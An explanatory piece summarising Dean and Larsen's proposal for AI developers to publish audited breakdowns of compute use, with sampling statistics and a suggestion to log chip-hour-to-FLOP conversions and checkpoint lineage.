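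The company then converts all the chips to a common unit and sorts the jobs into categories, using both AI and people. In one of Dean and Larsen's examples, research that improves capabilities takes 64% of the compute and serving customers takes 19%. Another 2% goes to customer use that feeds back into training. Safeguards and other research take 4% each, and 7% is idle.

Next, the company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with its methods and an estimate of the error. It also describes a random sample of perhaps 30 projects from the category that supposedly doesn't improve capabilities, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. Finally, an outside auditor verifies the disclosure.

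The random sample would catch large abuses more reliably than small ones. If 20% of the compute in that category went to improving capabilities, a sample of 30 projects would have about a 0.1% chance of including no disguised ones. At 5%, the chance would be about 21%. Both figures assume that the auditor would recognise a disguised project from its description.

Dean and Larsen don't think the basic system could withstand a company determined to cheat, which could use outside computing power without logging it or label capabilities work as something else. They think extra auditing measures could keep the error to about 6%, even under strong pressure to cheat. They also recommend that companies report through a channel with penalties for false statements, starting with the safety framework that SB 53 requires and moving to financial disclosures as soon as possible.

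An evaluator would need to add two things to these logs before using them to interpret a test score. The first is a conversion from chip-hours to FLOP. The invented model's pretraining took 10,000 H100s about 69 days, or 16.6 million chip-hours. If the auditor didn't know what share of peak speed the developer achieved, the total could be anywhere from 1.2 × 10^25 to 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer's training software usually measures this share, so the developer could easily include it.

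The second is a link between jobs and checkpoints. Dean and Larsen's log records which model was used for each job that serves customers, but has no such entry for research and training jobs. If it also recorded the checkpoint each training job started from and the one it produced, an auditor could add up the compute behind any version of a model. The log would also show the checkpoint lineage, and a company already keeping it for an auditor could give an outside evaluator the relevant entries with little extra work.
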